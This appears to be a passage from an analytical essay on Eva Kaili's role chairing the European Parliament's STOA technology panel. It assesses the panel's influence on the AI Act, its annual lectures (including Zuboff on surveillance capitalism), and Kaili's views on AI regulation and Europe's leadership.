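The European Science-Media Hub, STOA's own service for journalists, says in *STOA’s key work on artificial intelligence* that the panel's work contributed to the Parliament's discussions on the Act and was "fundamental" in preparing the debates on related laws, including the Data Act and the Digital Services Act. The first claim is modest and probably true, but the hub offers no evidence for the second, which is much stronger.

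Some evidence for the first claim comes from before the Commission proposed the Act. In October 2020 the Parliament voted by 559 to 44, with 88 abstentions, to ask for a law on the ethics of AI, according to its *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The committee text behind that vote, the Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), lists five STOA papers among its background documents, including the 2018 essays on whether to fear AI but not Boucher's overview. So the drafters knew of STOA's work and thought it relevant. But the papers share one entry in a long formal list, which doesn't link any of them to a particular demand.

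It is harder to credit the advisory board's comments with influencing the AI Act. The final Act has rules for general-purpose AI and gives people a right to complain about AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, and the board had raised both points in 2021. Whoever raised general-purpose AI showed foresight, but ChatGPT is a more likely reason why legislators acted on it, and demands for a complaints procedure are common when the EU regulates products.

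The Commission may have influenced STOA, rather than the reverse, on the Act's central idea of regulating AI according to its risk. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner in charge of digital policy, gave the keynote at the workshop where Kaili announced C4AI. She argued for caution with high-risk uses of AI, especially in healthcare and transport, and the panellists agreed that rules should follow an assessment of risk. The Commission published its own plans three weeks later, so STOA was probably hearing a policy the Commission had already largely settled.

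## How did Kaili present technology and foresight to legislators?

Kaili spoke to legislators mostly at STOA's public events, where she opened, moderated or closed the discussion while invited experts made the main arguments. The largest is the Annual Lecture, which has a prominent scientist or scholar as keynote speaker. STOA held four while she was chair, in 2017, 2018, 2020 and 2021. She set out her own views more fully in speeches and interviews, where she argued that Europe should lead in writing the rules for AI and persuade other countries to follow.

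### The lectures of 2017 and 2018

The 2017 lecture, on media in the age of AI, took place in Brussels on 21 November, according to DW Innovation's *Meet Us @ the STOA Annual Lecture*. Boucher, Kritikos and Lawrie (2017) report in *How should we manage media in the age of artificial intelligence?* that Kaili opened it by asking how far people can trust algorithms to make decisions for them. Her example was the newsfeed on platforms such as Facebook. She asked how anyone could judge the quality of its choices without knowing how the algorithm made them, according to EU Reporter's *AI the hidden algorithms shaping our lives* (2017).

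The keynote speaker, Nello Cristianini, who teaches AI at the University of Bristol, argued that developers train algorithms on "data in the wild", which had led to several forms of discrimination. People could not avoid supplying this data because they needed the same online systems for daily life. Cristianini saw promise in the GDPR, which was about to take effect, but he warned against repeating what happened with the EU's cookie rules, when websites responded with disclaimers and box-ticking.

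Michail Bletsas of the MIT Media Lab gave the best reply to Kaili's question, telling MEPs that transparency solves nothing unless some people really understand what is going on. Most users would learn very little from a newsfeed's published code. But a regulator can learn something without understanding the code, for example by setting up two accounts that differ in one respect and comparing their newsfeeds.

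Google and Facebook also sent speakers. Facebook's Richard Allan asked why people accept spam filters but object when a company filters other content. One answer is that people can check their spam folder but can't see what a newsfeed has left out.

The 2018 lecture, on 4 December, was about quantum technologies, AI and cybersecurity. Kaili introduced the two keynote speakers, according to Pataki and Molinari (2019). Earlier that day, at a conference of Europe's parliamentary technology offices, she led a session on how quantum technology, blockchain and AI interact.

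Anton Zeilinger, an Austrian physicist, explained that an ordinary computer's bits are either 0 or 1, while a quantum computer can also use a combination of the two, called a superposition. He said this would make certain problems vastly faster to solve. Describing 300 quantum bits in full can take 2^300 numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, but reading them out gives only 300 ordinary bits. Programmers therefore need methods that make the right answer likely to come out, and they have found such methods for only some problems.

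The other speaker, the Californian journalism teacher Esther Wojcicki, wanted students to spend 20% of their time on collaborative projects, and her talk had little to do with quantum technology.

STOA almost certainly held no lecture in 2019. The panel formed after that year's European elections was not due to discuss its priorities until 28 November, according to Kuljanic and Millar. Kritikos called the AI workshop of 29 January 2020 STOA's first event of the new term. STOA could have held a lecture before the May elections, but the other lectures in this period all took place late in the year.

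### Zuboff on surveillance capitalism

The 2020 lecture took place online on 9 December. The keynote speaker was Shoshana Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. *Surveillance capitalism and Europe's moral duty to shape a human-centric digital future* (Kritikos, 2021) gives the fullest account of what she said.

Zuboff argues that technology companies make money by recording people's private experience, often by hidden means, and using the data to predict what they will do. The companies sell these predictions to other businesses on what she calls "behavioural futures markets". For example, a phone app might record where a woman walks each morning, and a café might pay to reach her just before she usually buys coffee. The buyers can then nudge people's feelings and behaviour without their noticing, according to a summary of an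 earlier Zuboff talk in HIIG's *Packaging and scholarship* (2020).

Zuboff then argued that this knowledge gives companies power. They know a great deal about people, who know very little about them, and the secrecy makes it hard to fight back. She called this an "epistemic coup", a seizure of power through control of knowledge. She said the lack of limits stemmed from surveillance practices that the United States adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that the pandemic had increased the companies' revenues from surveillance.

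Zuboff wanted to regulate "upstream", by limiting what data companies may extract as well as what they do with it. She also wanted the law to recognise "epistemic rights", roughly people's rights over who may know what about their lives. EDRi's *Digital human rights and the future of democracy* (2020) reproduces her statement for the event, in which she wrote that "we march naked into the digital century" without the laws and institutions that democracy needs. The Commission was about to propose its two main laws on platforms, and she saw them as a chance for democracies to regain control.

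The case for upstream rules is strong, because outsiders can rarely check what a company does with data it already holds. The claim about power is weaker, since predicting behaviour is not the same as controlling it. Suppose targeting doubles the share of people who buy something after seeing an advert, from one in 1,000 to two in 1,000. The advert is then twice as valuable, but 998 in 1,000 people still don't buy. That is far from a coup, though small effects can matter across millions of people, perhaps in a close election.

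Rules on data collection would also affect services people want, such as traffic reports based on the location of drivers' phones. Legislators would have to decide which collection to allow, and that is probably the hardest part.

Zuboff responded to people who found her proposals unrealistic by saying in a lecture that habit had narrowed people's sense of what is possible (Inforrm, 2021). At a debate in 2021, she pointed out that societies had already banned markets in people and in human organs (Geese, 2021). Alexandra Geese, a German MEP on the STOA panel, wrote that the debate gave impetus to her work on the Digital Services Act, one of the two platform laws. The final Act was much weaker than Zuboff wanted. It bars platforms from targeting adverts at children by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive data such as religion, but leaves most other targeted advertising legal.

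Kaili sounded more alarmed than in 2017. In her opening remarks she said that digital technologies now pervasively influence behaviour as well as monitor it. She warned of "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, which she thought was eroding privacy, human agency and democracy. Her warning goes as far as Zuboff's claim about power and has the same weakness.

In closing, Kaili spoke of "taming the unaccountable power of tech companies", in Kritikos's paraphrase. Zuboff's statement for the event contains almost the same phrase, "the unaccountable power of the tech companies", so Kaili or Kritikos probably took it from her. The other two experts, the computer scientist Fredrik Heintz and the law professor Karen Yeung, both came from universities. In 2017 Google and Facebook had attended to answer their critics, but this time MEPs do not seem to have heard a defence of the industry.

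### Bengio and the ethics workshop

On 23 March 2021 STOA held an online workshop on the ethical governance of disruptive technologies with three EU-funded research projects. The Spanish MEP Susana Solís Pérez was the lead Panel member. The keynote speaker, Yoshua Bengio, discussed how governments could steer innovation towards long-term benefits for society. According to *Prioritising ethical principles in the governance of disruptive technologies* (García Higuera, Kritikos and colleagues, 2021), he suggested rewarding developers later, based on what their technology achieved, instead of relying only on grants.

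This would give developers a reason to care about results. But small companies and universities need money before they have results, so such rewards could favour organisations that are already rich. Somebody would also have to decide years later how much good a technology had done.

Bengio's call for wider data sharing can be compatible with the limits on collection that Zuboff had asked for three months earlier. For example, hospitals could share medical records under strict safeguards while advertisers are denied access to them. Kaili wanted both. She complained in October 2021 that EU countries had been unable to combine their data early in the pandemic because they had collected it to different standards. She did not explain how to decide which data to share.

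Kaili closed the workshop with the EU commissioner Mariya Gabriel. According to García Higuera and colleagues, Kaili called for a harmonised EU approach that put ethical and social values first, and for experts from different fields to work with the technology's users. SHERPA, one of the three projects, attributes the call for a harmonised approach to both Kaili and Gabriel. One of the panels had reached a more definite conclusion, that certification and self-regulation were not enough to deal with biased algorithms.

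### 6G and the 500 billion devices

The 2021 lecture covered edge computing, 6G and satellite communications. Edge computing processes data on or near the device that produces it, instead of in a distant data centre. This saves time and network capacity but uses the device's limited power, so engineers have to plan the computing and the communication together.

Thierry Breton, then the internal market commissioner, argued that Europe's digital sovereignty depended on its ability to develop such technologies. Vincent Poor of Princeton University explained the reasons for 6G, the next generation of mobile networks, and some of its security problems. Kaili moderated and stressed the importance of semiconductors for Europe's autonomy.

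*STOA Annual Lecture 2021*, STOA's official write-up (García, Delgado Callico and Hrytsai, 2021), gives an estimate that the world would have more than 500 billion connected devices by 2025, "nearly 100 smart objects per inhabitant of the planet". It gives the figure without a source and does not attribute it to Kaili or any other speaker.

The forecast of 500 billion devices was more than ten times too high, since most industry estimates for 2025 are in the low tens of billions. The arithmetic was also wrong, because 500 billion devices among about 8 billion people is about 60 each, not 100. STOA repeated both numbers in its annual report the following July. Nothing in the lecture depended on them, but a body that advises legislators on technology should have noticed the errors.

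Andrea Renda, a researcher at a Brussels think tank, mentioned a similar forecast at another event that autumn. Papunen reports in *All-encompassing transformation, creative AI and superhumans* that Renda said there might be a trillion connected devices by 2035. Reaching that number from 25 billion in 2025 would require growth of about 45% a year.

### Kaili's own themes

Kaili often said that nobody can stop innovation but that governments can shape it. In *Making digital transformation work for the benefit of all citizens* (Kaili, 2020), based on a 2019 talk, she gave the example of an insurer that uses AI to identify people likely to develop a chronic disease and then refuses to cover them. This makes the insurer more profitable but discriminates against those people, so she wanted rules to prevent it. She told Euronews (2020) that having no regulation leads to more problems later and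 makes it harder to go back.

Kaili explained her approach at most length in October 2021, in a conversation with Michael Kratsios, a former US chief technology officer who was then working for the AI company Scale AI. The transcript is in Scale AI's *AI Regulation is Coming* (2021). Kaili said she was "not pro-banning technologies" and wanted citizens to have choices. People should be able to refuse to let companies use their data, or to receive a reward for it. Zuboff had compared the trade in personal data to the trade in organs and wanted to abolish it. Kaili shared much of Zuboff's analysis of the problem but would have let people take part in that market.

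Kaili also predicted, correctly, that the AI Act would require a notice when people are watching a deepfake or talking to a bot. She expected the Parliament to agree on its position before the summer of 2022, but it took about a year longer.

Kaili also regularly discussed international cooperation. According to *New STOA series of podcasts on artificial intelligence* (Boucher, 2021), she and the OECD's Anthony Gooch discussed why countries should cooperate on AI in STOA's first podcast with the OECD. They also discussed how parliaments could help, including by promoting human autonomy. The title of an interview published by SHERPA in February 2021 describes her as "advocating for ethical AI" (SHERPA, 2021).

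Kaili wrote in her preamble to STOA's 2021 annual report that the panel had "played a key bridging role between scientific knowledge and political decision-making". She said in Innovation News Network's *Emerging technologies* that STOA tells legislators about a technology's challenges and possibilities and gives them options for new laws.

Kaili used little of the foresight method in her own speeches. She usually described a single transformation that had already begun and then asked what kind of future people wanted, rather than comparing possible futures. In a keynote on 29 September 2021, for example, she asked what it would mean for humanity if AI could master creativity too. That is a good question for a foresight study, but she did not set out possible answers.

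### From the automation study to Boston

Kaili used STOA's research in her remarks to the Boston Global Forum, an American group working on an international accord on AI. In June 2021 she said that technological change was "far from being deterministic in its nature and effects", according to Boston Global Forum's *Eva Kaili participated at the AI International Accord Committee* (2021). The automation study she had led was published five months earlier, and STOA summarises it as arguing that technological change "is non-deterministic in its nature and effects".

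Kaili also called for "a new social contract" and "people-centric" management of change, much like the study's digital social contract and human-centred approach. Both called for more people to share in the benefits of automation. So many matches in one short statement are unlikely to be a coincidence. Kaili or whoever drafted her remarks probably had the study or its brief to hand, though she did not mention the study.

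Kaili changed the idea in Boston, presenting the social contract as a basis for global rules on AI and the EU as an example of a "supranational social contract". She dropped the study's focus on workers and unions and, unlike the study, did not make clear who would have to do what.

The study may also have made her more cautious about jobs. In the text based on her 2019 talk, she said digital technology could destroy the link between employment and income. The study was more guarded, and she did not repeat the warning in her Boston remarks.

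She was less careful when describing the law. She told the Boston group that the AI Act, then only a draft, was "prohibiting mass surveillance". Four months later she told Kratsios that MEPs had not yet decided whether to completely ban face recognition in public spaces.

### Superintelligence and loss of control

Kaili spoke only briefly about superintelligence and loss of control. Speaking to Kratsios, she described a range from simple automation to "super intelligence, where we cannot understand the decisions being taken". She said people would have "minimum control" if such a system could also carry out its decisions autonomously. She is not known to have said anything about AI causing human extinction.

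Kaili was describing a system that people can't understand, which could be true of a fairly ordinary AI. Häggström had described a different danger to STOA in 2017, a highly capable machine with goals of its own. Kaili's remedies, such as human oversight and monitoring after a product's release, suit the first problem better than the second.

She made a much bolder claim in the text based on her 2019 talk. It defines the Singularity as the point when the difference between human and machine intelligence disappears, and states that "we are close to that point". Her instinct was arguably better than Boucher's in his more sceptical 2020 overview, but she gave no evidence, and the lack of a date makes her claim hard to test. She then went straight on to inequality and jobs, and did not discuss whether people could control such machines.

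### Does Europe lead?

Kaili ended the 2021 lecture by saying that Europe leads the way to human-centric innovation and should make sure that other countries follow. The panellists were less sure, and agreed that the next five years would determine who played which role.

Those five years are now almost over, and critics doubt that Europe leads even in policy. Tech Policy Press' *AI hype is steering EU policy off course* argues that the European Commission relies on the views of American technology executives and has built their speculation about general AI into its plans. If so, Europe is following the companies it hoped to regulate. Others, especially in the United States, complain that the EU's rules are protectionist and stifle innovation, according to VUB, a Brussels university.

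Kaili's best answer is that she meant leadership in rules, not in companies. She told Kratsios that Europe was not trying to build its own Silicon Valley and that its ambition was "not to compete, is to collaborate". She cited the GDPR as proof that Europe could set standards for the internet. Kratsios agreed that the EU had acted on privacy where the US Congress had failed to, and that the internet had survived. His support is useful because he worked in the industry and had served in an American government.

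This answer works better for the GDPR than for AI. The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 put more weight on competitiveness, and Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *3 Questions on the "AI Continent Action Plan" to Alexandra Geese MEP* describes it as having "no more talk of bans or limitations". The EU has since delayed parts of the AI Act. Passing a broad AI law early was a kind of leadership, but other countries are less likely to copy rules that Europe is loosening. Kaili also told Kratsios that Europe seemed "quite ahead" in research and in developing new technologies, but she offered no evidence for that.

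### The summit of November 2022

Kaili, by then the Vice-President responsible for STOA, hosted the European Tech Futures Summit at the Parliament from 14 to 17 November 2022. She opened it with an online discussion of AI and sustainability, according to Diplomat Magazine's *AI and the Green Agenda*. The speakers were Jennifer Courant of Deutsche Bank and two academics from the Hertie School in Berlin, Joanna Bryson and Lynn Kaack.

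They discussed why sustainability belonged at a technology summit, which European innovations and policies could help, and how AI could serve environmental and social goals. The magazine's account mentions greener energy systems and better-designed infrastructure as possible uses. It also includes the argument that people can regulate AI because they design and build it, which is close to what Kaili had said in Boston. But the account doesn't identify who gave each answer, so none can safely be attributed to her.
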